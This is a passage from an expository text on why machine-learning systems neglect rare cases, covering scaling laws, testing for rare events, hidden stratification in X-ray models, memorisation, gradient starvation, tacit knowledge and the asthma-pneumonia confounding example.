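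Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a similar account based on skills. They supposed that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that how often each skill is useful follows Zipf's law, and that a model learns a skill only if the training data contain some minimum number of examples that use it. The error then falls with the same exponent as in Hutter's model. If the minimum were 100 examples, a model would need about 10 million training examples to learn a skill useful in one case in 100,000.

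One experiment used an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed Zipf's law so that the most common came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. The average error fell smoothly as the training data grew, but the network failed each subtask until the data passed a certain size, then learned it fairly abruptly. It generally learned the common subtasks first. The pattern was less clear in real language models. On most of the words and word fragments that the models had to predict, performance improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one.

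*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this account to models trained on the same text several times. Its derivation assumes that repetition creates no new rare skills, which is plausible for the same reason that neighbouring frames add little.

Some of the evidence that skills have Zipf-like frequencies is suggestive at best. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.23 for the frequencies of 65,026 scholarly concepts, very close to the 1.24 that Michaud and colleagues measured for the skills of a language model. However, the exponent for concepts ranged from about 1 in broad fields to between 3 and 4 in niche topics, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

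Power-law scaling can also arise without a long tail. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small models to predict random walks on a graph of 8,192 points. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, but the models' error still fell as a power of the amount of data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, proposed that scaling occurs in language models because more data lets them detect weaker links between distant words and so use more of the preceding text. From two measured properties of the text, the researchers accurately predicted how quickly error fell in small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

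A smooth scaling law is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning rare cases in order of frequency. The absence formula is more reliable because it requires only that the examples be sampled randomly and independently.

### Testing on rare cases

If one encounter in 100,000 involves a person on the ground, a developer who tests a car's software on 100,000 random encounters has a 37 per cent chance of including no such person. If the test includes one and the software detects him, the developer learns very little, because software that misses 95 per cent of such people would still pass that test 5 per cent of the time.

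The rule of three gives the number of successes needed. If the software fails on a fraction *f* of encounters with the case, its chance of handling *k* independent encounters without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*k*. This falls to 5 per cent when *k* is about 3/*f*. The developer therefore needs about 300 encounters without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If the case turns up once in 100,000 examples, this takes about 30 million random examples. If the software fails once, the developer needs about 470 encounters, or 47 million examples.

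A developer can avoid most of this cost by staging the encounters with dummies on a test track. But 300 runs past the same dummy in the same position are no more independent than 300 frames of the same man, so the developer has to vary the clothing, posture, lighting and surroundings.

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* describes using importance sampling to estimate crash rates. Testers choose certain situations more often than they occur in traffic, then weight each result by the situation's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. The weighting keeps the estimate from being too pessimistic. The method requires a good model of traffic, and situations missing from that model are never tested.

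### Failures hidden in an average

A system can fail on many cases of one kind and still have a good average test score. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) showed this for systems that read X-rays. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several groups of similar cases. When nobody has marked these groups in the data, the system may do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification.

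Their clearest example is pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. They measured the AUC of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. AUC is the probability that the model scores an X-ray with the condition higher than one without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

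The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for films with a chest drain and 0.77 for films without one. Drains appeared in 80 per cent of the pneumothorax films in the test set, so the overall score mostly reflected the easier group. The patients without drains most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

In another test, a system detected 98.1 per cent of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1 per cent of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0 per cent of the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures were therefore 13 per cent of the total but about seven of the twelve misses.

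Poor results also had causes other than rarity. On limb X-rays labelled simply as normal or abnormal, a model achieved an AUC of 0.98 for metal hardware, which made up 11 per cent of cases, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43 per cent. Degenerative disease is harder to see than hardware, and the original labels had marked only 60 per cent of it as abnormal, so the model was partly trained to ignore it.

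A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by looking through the model's mistakes. A simple program that grouped similar films partly identified the problem too. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the films in a group with many errors and 84 per cent of those in a group with few. The program did not usefully separate the limb X-rays.

Developers more often divide test results by attributes already in the patient's record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticises this approach because it misses whatever the record omits. It adds that grouping X-rays by a network's internal features can also fail, because training encourages networks to ignore variations that seem irrelevant to the label. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers can most easily get.

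Software may also miss more cases in different groups than people do. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* reports that, in one arm of the study, unaided readers detected 78.4 per cent of lung opacities on chest films with a medical device present and 90.2 per cent on films without one. The software alone detected 100 per cent with a device and 96.7 per cent without. A developer who tested only the films that doctors find hard could therefore overlook the software's weak points.

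### The curse of rarity

Dangerous situations on the road present both of these problems, in training and in testing. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argued that most available data contain very little information about safety-critical events, because these events are so rare and driving involves so many variables. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

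Liu and Feng's mathematical argument concerns the gradient, which indicates how training should adjust the numbers inside a model. Training estimates it by averaging over a batch of examples. They considered an idealised problem in which ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, so all the useful information comes from critical events, which make up a share ρ of the data. The ordinary examples still add random noise. Under a further assumption, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the ordinary examples contributed exactly zero, or at least a million times for one-in-a-million events.

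Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, on which a one-in-a-million event scores 6. In terms of ρ itself, the variance is proportional to 1/ρ. They also assume that critical events do not tend to produce larger gradients than ordinary ones, which they consider plausible mainly at the start of training. Later, a badly handled emergency might well produce a larger gradient than a quiet street, which would reduce the factor. The theorem is a good explanation of why critical events can get lost among ordinary ones, but the factor of a million does not measure how much harder training is in practice.

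Liu and Feng also wrote that in safety-critical perception, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods of rebalancing data coped with ratios below about a thousand to one. They estimated that testing a car's safety on ordinary roads would take hundreds of millions of miles. An earlier version of their article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), put the human rate at about one fatality in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatality to show that a car was no worse than human drivers.

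That version also warned against training only on crashes, because the model needs near-misses to learn from dangerous situations that the car handled correctly.

Liu and Feng thought the shape of the distribution, long-tailed or not, was not essential to the problem. This is reasonable for any one kind of event, since the data needed to learn or test it depend on its own frequency. But the shape matters for the total risk. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that each rare situation may be unlikely, but there are so many of them that their combined risk cannot be ignored. He compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A million Powerball tickets would probably not include a grand prize, since the odds are about 1 in 292 million, but someone who left that prize out of the calculation would badly misjudge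 the lottery.

A rare situation can consist entirely of familiar things. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if he wants to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until he turns the sign to "slow". The training data may include thousands of poles, pedestrians and stop signs but not this combination, and the number of possible combinations is enormous.

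Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. This definition rightly draws attention to what the developer failed to collect. But he also counts any mistake not due to faulty equipment as an edge case, which makes it true by definition that edge cases cause most mistakes. The claim about combined risk does not depend on this definition, and it implies that fixing rare kinds of case one at a time achieves little. In the invented example above, fixing a thousand of the one-in-a-million kinds would reduce their combined share of encounters only from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

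More driving exposes more of these situations. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles has about a 90 per cent chance of not occurring in a million-mile trial, while a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month will encounter it about once a month. Companies can then add examples of it to the training data, but Koopman warns that this may not correct the behaviour. He cites a news report from March 2026 about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

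## Why training neglects the rare cases it has

Adding examples of a rare case to the training data may do little to change how the system behaves, because the training loss is usually an average over all examples and a rare case makes up very little of it.

Suppose the data consist of subpopulations, which are groups of similar cases inside a labelled class, such as fallen people within "pedestrian". If the first group makes up a share π₁ of the examples and the model's average loss on it is *L*₁, and so on for the others, the training loss is

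*L* = π₁*L*₁ + π₂*L*₂ + π₃*L*₃ + …

How often each kind of case appears in the collected data determines these weights. Nobody chooses them, and they don't reflect how much harm a mistake would do.

If 100 of a million images show fallen people, a model that misses all 100 loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If a developer uses 10,000 images to test a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.17 points, so a difference of 0.01 would go unnoticed.

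Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a more sensitive measure than accuracy. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If the model gives "person" a probability of 1 per cent in each of the 100 images, its loss on each is 4.6. Together they add only 0.00046 to the average loss, and reducing the loss on each of the other 999,900 images by 0.00046 would lower the average by about as much as eliminating the loss on these 100. A rule in a knowledge base is not weighted by how often it applies.

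### Common cases come first

The gradient used in each training step is a sum with the same weights. If examples of standing and fallen people push the same number in the model in opposite directions, the standing examples determine which way it moves until their average gradient is about 10,000 times smaller than that of the fallen examples.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, worked through a simple case in which each group has a parameter of its own. With step size α, the fraction of the distance to the best value that remains after *t* steps of plain gradient descent is

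(1 − απ)^*t*

If α is 1, the parameter for a group that makes up half the data covers 99.9 per cent of the distance in ten steps. The parameter for a group that makes up one example in 10,000 still has 37 per cent of the distance to go after 10,000 steps. Much larger steps would not solve the problem, because they would make the common group's parameter overshoot.

Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. In one experiment, they started with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each. They made the new classes by copying existing images and putting a barcode in the corner. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, although these contained half the images. The slowdown appeared even when every step used all the data, so random batches with few rare examples,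 the problem Liu and Feng analysed, cannot be the only cause.

Adam, a common method for training language models, made progress on both halves. It scales each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, which largely cancels the weight π. This remedies slow training, but Kunstner and colleagues measured only the training loss, which does not show whether a model handles new examples. Each of their rare classes also had its own output parameters, but fallen people share the output "pedestrian" with other pedestrians, so Adam may help less with them.

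Even without Adam, the fallen people's share of the loss grows as training proceeds. If all groups start with the same average loss, the fallen people account for 0.01 per cent of the total. Once the average loss on the other images has dropped to a ten-thousandth of that on the fallen people, the two groups contribute equally. The model can then reduce the remaining loss by learning what people on the ground have in common. But a large model can also do so by linking each of the 100 images to its label through incidental details, such as a particular coat or kerb, which would help little on a different street.

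### Why one example looks like noise

A low training loss on rare cases is weak evidence that a model has learned them. Deep networks typically label 95 to 100 per cent of their training images correctly, but often only 50 to 80 per cent of new ones. They can even learn random labels for more than 90 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that fitting individual examples in this way is often necessary for good accuracy. He counts a label as memorised if the model predicts it when the example is in the training data but probably would not if the example were missing. He assumed that a model often cannot predict the labels in a subpopulation until it has been trained on at least one member. The training algorithm then has to determine, in effect, how much weight to give an example unlike any other.

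Suppose there are *n* training examples. A kind of case with frequency 1/*n* has a 37 per cent chance of appearing exactly once, and a kind 100 times rarer has a chance of about 1 per cent. If there are 37 times as many of the rarer kinds, about half of the examples seen once will come from each group. Memorising an example from the more common group can improve accuracy on a share 1/*n* of future cases, but memorising one from the rarer group has almost no benefit. A learning algorithm with only the data cannot distinguish the two groups, so it has to memorise examples from both to get the benefit of the more common ones.

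Feldman calculated the cost of refusing to do so. Let τ be the expected frequency of a kind of case, given that it appeared exactly once. If α stands for the frequency of a kind, then

τ = average of α²(1 − α)^(*n* − 1) ÷ average of α(1 − α)^(*n* − 1)

where both averages run over the possible frequencies. The excess error, compared with the best possible learner, is at least τ times the number of once-seen training examples that the model gets wrong.

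With 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, τ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses will get nine-tenths of these examples wrong. Its excess error is 0.47 × 17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, on top of the 15 per cent that even the best learner would make. Without a long tail, few kinds have frequencies near 1/*n*, so the excess error almost disappears.

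The argument also applies to some mislabelled examples. A wrong label is easy to spot when many similar examples are labelled correctly, but when an example is the only one of its kind, its label is still the best evidence available. Ignoring all such labels would do more harm than accepting a few wrong ones.

An expert can often supply the missing assurance that a case is real and will recur, as in Gaines and Shaw's demonstration with Induct.

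*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) proved that a learner may have to retain much more than the label. In one of the paper's problems, each subpopulation has some fixed features, and the rest vary at random. A learner with a single example from a subpopulation cannot tell which features are fixed, so a near-optimal model has to encode the irrelevant ones too. The thyroid specialist faced the same problem with case 41 but had the medical knowledge to resolve it.

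### Measuring what networks memorise

Feldman's theory assumes that memorising one example helps with others from the same subpopulation. He showed that this holds for some simple methods and thought it likely for deep networks. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea with two scores. The memorisation score of a training image is

P(correct on the image | trained with it) − P(correct on the image | trained without it)

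The influence score of a training image on a test image is the same difference, but with accuracy measured on the test image.

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, each on a random 70 per cent of the training data. For every image, they could then compare the networks trained on it with those that were not. Leaving out one image at a time would have required millions of training runs.

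About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Those scoring near 1 were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images, as the theory predicts. Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs of images from the same class in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92 per cent of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had that large an effect.

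In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of an influential training image and a test image it affected. The pairs involved 888 test images and at most 1,015 of the 50,000 training images. Removing these training images lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. The influential training images therefore mostly helped the model classify a small number of similar test images.

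This is strong evidence that a single example can matter, but weaker evidence that a network learns a rare kind of case more generally. Influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs taken together, like neighbouring frames of a driving video. More than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs came from separate sets of photographs, but the images still looked very similar. A memorised picture of a man lying on his back in daylight might help a network recognise another man in the same position and light, but not a woman curled up at night.

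In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress memorisation directly. They gave each training image an additional random label and trained an extra output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. Since the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can succeed only if those features preserve details of individual images. It reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers then added a penalty that discouraged the network from producing features that preserve such details.

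They also applied the penalty to ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with few training images in some classes. The network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on larger classes improved in some cases but not others. On the full ImageNet, a moderate penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5 per cent. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy, partly because the training and test sets contain near-duplicates.

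The result on small classes fits Feldman's theory, but the penalty used on ImageNet-LT was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full collection. In a separate check on ImageNet, Becker and colleagues kept reshuffling the random labels so that no network could memorise them, and a strong penalty still lowered accuracy. The penalty may therefore have harmed small classes partly for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

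The two studies also measured different things. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between Becker and colleagues' measure and Feldman and Zhang's score was only 0.08. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers use inconsistent and sometimes contradictory definitions of memorization. Feldman and Zhang's score is more relevant to rare cases because it is high when a model cannot predict an image's label from the rest of the data.

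### Simple cues

Networks can learn to rely on a simple cue that gives the right answer on the training data but is not what the developer wanted them to learn. This is called shortcut learning. A horse named Hans, famous in 1904 for tapping out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof, was similarly responding to slight, unconscious movements by his trainer. The chest drains in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' X-rays were probably such a shortcut, since the model did much worse on X-rays without them.

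Training neglects rare cases partly because of cross-entropy loss. The gradient from a training example is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If one cue raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and every other useful cue in the same image gets a fiftieth of the gradient it had before.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) showed that frequent features slow the learning of infrequent ones and named this effect gradient starvation. In its example of telling cats from dogs, a difference in light intensity was a much more frequent cue than whiskers or the shape of the animal. The network did not learn the less frequent cues, although they were in the images.

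*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that when two linked features differ in strength, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker. The proof applies to very wide networks, which behave almost linearly, when they classify data into two classes. In a small demonstration, separating two groups of points at first required a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that one coordinate was enough, the network ignored the other. Training for longer, switching to the Adam optimiser and adding several common forms of regularisation did not change this. If new data contain the same dominant feature, ignoring the others may do no harm and can even prevent overfitting.

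For a pedestrian detector, the dominant cue might be an upright outline. Images of standing people also show shoes, hands and faces, which would help the detector recognise someone on the ground. But once the outline alone gives the right answer, those images provide little gradient for learning anything else. The 100 images of fallen people still provide a strong gradient because the outline fails on them, but the network may memorise so few images.

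### Steps that remove rare cases

Developers often take further steps to make a model simpler, smaller, more private or less affected by errors in the data. Each of these can weaken what the model has learned from rare examples.

Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. A common form, weight decay, penalises large parameters. Suppose again that each group has its own parameter, whose best value is 1. If the strength of the penalty is λ, minimising the weighted squared error plus the penalty gives

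*w* = π/(π + λ)

When λ is 0.001, the parameter settles at 0.998 for a group that makes up half the data, but at 0.09 for a group that makes up one example in 10,000. The penalty therefore prevents the model from learning most of what it could have learned about the rarer group.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, tested weight decay on networks that had to add up the labels of three small images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared only once in training. The test examples contained two of these characters together, a combination that never appeared in training. Without weight decay, three networks that processed each image separately had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. With strong weight decay, their test losses rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. The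 training loss was still no higher than about 0.05, so a developer watching only that figure could easily have missed the problem. But the test reused the same ten pictures, so it measured whether the networks could recombine memorised images, not whether they could recognise new drawings of the characters.

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing the parameters that seem to matter least. If a developer ranks parameters by their effect on the average loss, those used only for the fallen people rank near the bottom. If the developer ranks them by size, weight decay may already have made those parameters small. Brown and colleagues' theorem suggests that compression inevitably reduces accuracy when many kinds of case appear only once. For some of their problems, a near-optimal model trained on scarce data has to be exponentially larger than one that would suffice with plenty of data. The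 theorem covers idealised problems with independent subpopulations, and it does not establish how much accuracy a particular pruned network would lose on rare cases.

Differential privacy limits memorisation by design. In its basic form, it guarantees that including or removing any one example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose networks trained without an image classify it correctly 10 per cent of the time. If ε is 1, networks trained with it can classify it correctly at most 27 per cent of the time. With *k* similar images the factor grows to e^(*k*ε), so the limit is tightest for kinds of image that appear only once or twice.

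Feldman cites a comparison in which the same models reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on MNIST without privacy protection and 98 per cent with it. On street photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent. Feldman also cites a study in which private models failed mainly on outliers and atypical examples, and another in which accuracy fell more for less well represented groups. A hospital might reasonably accept lower accuracy to protect its patients' privacy, but it would need to check accuracy separately for patients with unusual conditions, because the average would not show a larger drop among them.

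Data cleaning can remove rare cases before training begins. If 1 per cent of the labels in a million images are wrong, a developer might train a preliminary model and discard the 10,000 images with the highest loss. Images of fallen people will probably have a high loss too, so the developer will discard many of them along with the mislabelled images. Test accuracy may still improve, because removing thousands of wrong labels can easily add more than the 0.01 points that the images of fallen people account for.

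Feldman and Zhang ran an experiment close to this kind of filtering. Removing the 32 per cent of ImageNet training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The images a filter would be most likely to remove therefore contributed more to accuracy, on average, than images chosen at random. But memorisation can reduce accuracy when enough labels are wrong. When Becker and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of ImageNet's labels, suppressing memorisation substantially improved test accuracy.

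Voting over labels has a similar effect on cases that most annotators get wrong. Suppose three people label each image independently and the developer keeps the majority answer. If each person is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 30 per cent chance of recognising a heap under a coat as a person, the majority is right only 22 per cent of the time, and with five annotators this falls to 16 per cent. Voting therefore makes the labels of ordinary images more reliable but discards many correct answers on the hardest ones. In practice annotators are not independent, which would change the figures but not the direction of the effect. Keeping the individual answers would at least let the developer find the images on which people disagreed.

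### Features learned from common cases

Feldman's theory makes its most pessimistic predictions when common cases provide no information about rare ones, but often they provide some. Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (*Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning*, 2022) studied this with artificial sentences in which each word belongs to a concept, such as dairy, vegetable or meat, and the order of the concepts determines the sentence's category.

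Suppose that one rare category pattern is dairy, dairy, vegetable, meat, vegetable, and its only training example is "cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek". The test sentence "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce" follows the same pattern but has a different word in every position, so a model that compares words directly finds no match. But a network may have learned from common sentences that butter and cheese play the same role, as do chicken and beef. If it represents words in the same category the same way, its representations of the two sentences are identical, and one example of the rare pattern is enough.

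Laurent and colleagues proved that the features have to be learned. They considered nine-word sentences with a vocabulary of 150 words, five concepts and 1,000 categories. Any system that uses features fixed in advance and copies the label of the most similar training example fails on at least 98.4 per cent of rare test sentences, averaged over all possible versions of the task. Random guessing would fail on 99.9 per cent. This average gives equal weight to every way of sorting words into concepts, whereas a real developer would know that butter resembles cheese. Given the right concepts, the same copying rule makes no mistakes, provided that different categories have different patterns.

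Such transfer requires rare cases to consist of parts that also occur in common ones, and training on the common cases has to lead the network to learn those parts. A detector trained on standing people could recognise someone on the ground if it had learned shoes, hands and faces, but not if it had learned only the upright outline. Transfer also fails when a familiar part has a new meaning. In Koopman's example of the worker holding a stop sign, a network could recognise both the person and the sign, and the car could still drive on when it should wait.

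The design of the network also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the three successful networks processed each image separately before combining the results. A fourth mixed the three images from its first layer onwards, and its test loss was about 23, with or without weight decay, although it had fitted the training data almost as well as the other three. A similar gap appeared when the rare item was the digit 9 and most of the test combinations were new. The successful networks had an advantage because people had designed them to treat each input as three separate images. A street scene is not already divided in this way, and a heap under a coat may show no shoes, hands or face.

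## Tacit knowledge in interviews and in data

Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a familiar face among thousands, but few can explain how they do it. Polanyi also held that all knowledge rests on tacit knowledge. Applying even a written rule requires judging whether a case falls under it. For example, no one can follow a rule about stopping for shapes that could be people without being able to tell which shapes those are.

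Expert systems often left that judgement to their users. The Garvan rule that came from case 41 applies to sick patients, so somebody had to decide whether a patient was sick and enter the answer. The knowledge base recorded the exception but not how to recognise a sick patient, which still depended on the doctor's skill.

The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from stating it. People could state relational tacit knowledge but have not, perhaps because it is secret or because they assume everyone knows it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain. For example, a cyclist cannot explain how he balances, though scientists might one day explain it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by taking part. It includes knowing what counts as a polite request, or when drivers in a particular city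 will give way to a bicycle. Collins could not see how anyone would make this kind explicit.

Collins had studied a case in which written accounts were not enough. A team at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had spent 20 years measuring the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. Western laboratories had long struggled to reproduce the results and grew suspicious of them. They regained trust in the results only when Russian and Western scientists made the measurements together.

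Close observation can sometimes help people put a skill into words. When the Japanese company Matsushita began developing a home bread-making machine in 1985, its engineers could not get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, one of the software developers, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then needed a year of trials to build a prototype that could do the same.

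### What experts can say and what they can show

Expert systems therefore preserved only some kinds of tacit knowledge. Interviews are good at bringing out relational tacit knowledge, such as the "blue widgets" that nobody had mentioned to D'Agapeyeff's engineer, but poor at bringing out perceptual skill. PUFF's inputs were measurements of a patient's breathing, so its engineers never had to explain how a doctor recognises breathlessness by looking.

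The economist David Autor used the term "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014 for the way tacit knowledge limits automation. Programmers could automate a task if people could describe its steps, but they struggled to automate many everyday tasks that need judgement or common sense because nobody could describe how to do them. Autor saw machine learning as one possible way to overcome this, since a program might infer from examples what people could not explain. Another was to simplify the machine's surroundings so that it needed less judgement.

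The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati agrees that learning was the right approach to perception. In *Polanyi's Revenge*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, he points out that programs could play chess or reason like specialists long before they could recognise faces, almost the reverse of the order in which babies develop. Perception improved only after the internet made labelled examples plentiful.

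He objects to using the same approach where people already have explicit knowledge. He mentions researchers who trained a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although simple rules govern the puzzle. He also describes companies that turn their operating procedures into training data so that a model can learn the procedures from the data, and compares this to a new employee refusing all advice on procedures and insisting on learning by observation.

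Kambhampati admits that his evidence about companies is anecdotal. Staff also depart from written procedures, so an employee who only read them would miss part of how the company works. He concedes that observation might reveal such patterns but considers it a very inefficient way to learn the job. He argues more convincingly that a doctor can question a stated rule but has little common ground with a system that learned from raw data. He cites a commercially approved melanoma detector that was easily misled by surgical ink beside harmless moles. The article appeared before language models that accept written instructions were widely used, and he did not consider this way of giving a learned system explicit knowledge.

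Asking experts for examples instead of rules does not remove the difficulty of capturing tacit knowledge. Bloomfield asked why experts who cannot fully explain their decisions should be any better at choosing examples that cover their expertise or listing the attributes that matter. Using camera images avoids part of this problem because nobody has to choose the attributes in advance, but a table of patient records contains only the columns somebody chose to include.

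A learned rule can also fit every example but miss the principle behind them. Bloomfield gave the rule-induction program Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, each marked "yes" if it lay on the line X = Y and "no" if it did not. A person would soon see the rule, but the program divided the graph into "yes" and "no" areas and would classify a new point by the area it fell in. More examples would shrink the areas and make the answers more accurate without producing the rule. This is partly a weakness of the tool, since a program able to subtract Y from X could have found the rule.

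Bloomfield was particularly wary of a proposal to save specialists' time by learning rules directly from medical records and consulting the specialists only later. Clinicians took part from the start in a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh, but the programs still learned a dangerous rule from such records.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The project aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less than hospital care and is usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die. The researchers had records of 14,199 adult patients from 78 American hospitals, and about 11 per cent of the patients had died. Clinical experts selected 46 variables, including age, asthma, blood pressure and laboratory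 results. The researchers built their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

In tests, fewer than 1.5 per cent of the patients died among the roughly 30 per cent that each model rated safest. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, had made one of the methods, a program that learned if-then rules, more cautious. They penalised labelling a patient low-risk who then died up to 80 times as heavily as the opposite mistake. When the penalty was 30 times as heavy, the program labelled 1,521 test patients low-risk, of whom 15 had died, which met the clinicians' target of about 1 per cent.

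But all these patients had been in hospital. Both groups of researchers acknowledged they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home.

That assumption was unsafe for people with asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the program had learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real. They explained that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The 46 variables described the patients but not whether they received intensive care, so a model could link the better survival only to asthma.

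These invented figures show how treatment can reverse an association:

| Invented example | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths with intensive care | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20 of 100 (20%) | 36 of 900 (4%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |
| No asthma | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 920 of 10,000 (9.2%) |

With either kind of care, asthma doubles the risk of death. But 90 per cent of the patients with asthma receive intensive care, compared with 10 per cent of the others, so fewer of them die overall. A model without information about treatment has only the last column to learn from. For patients with asthma, it estimates

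P(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%

A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the risk of death without intensive care. If treatment at home is no better than ordinary hospital care, that risk is 20 per cent. Sending all 1,000 patients with asthma home would then lead to 200 deaths instead of 56.

### Why more records of the same kind do not help

With 1,000 patients, chance would typically move the estimate of 5.6 per cent by about 0.7 percentage points, and with 100,000 by only 0.07 points. Adding patients would bring the estimate closer to 5.6 per cent but not to 20 per cent.

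Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not expose the error. Doctors treated those patients the same way, so the asthma rule would improve the model's score. A heavier penalty for missed deaths, like the one Ambrosino and colleagues used, would not help much either, because few of the patients with asthma died.

Cooper and colleagues trained neural networks on samples of 100 to 6,000 patients to test how more data affected overall accuracy. The error rate hardly fell beyond about 3,000 patients. They concluded that more records with the same variables, from the same patient population, were unlikely to improve the network.

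With records of how doctors treated each patient, an analyst could compare patients who received similar care. The comparison would be harder than in the invented table, because doctors also send patients to intensive care when they are severely ill in ways the records may not show. And if every patient with asthma received intensive care, the records would contain no evidence about how such patients fare without it.

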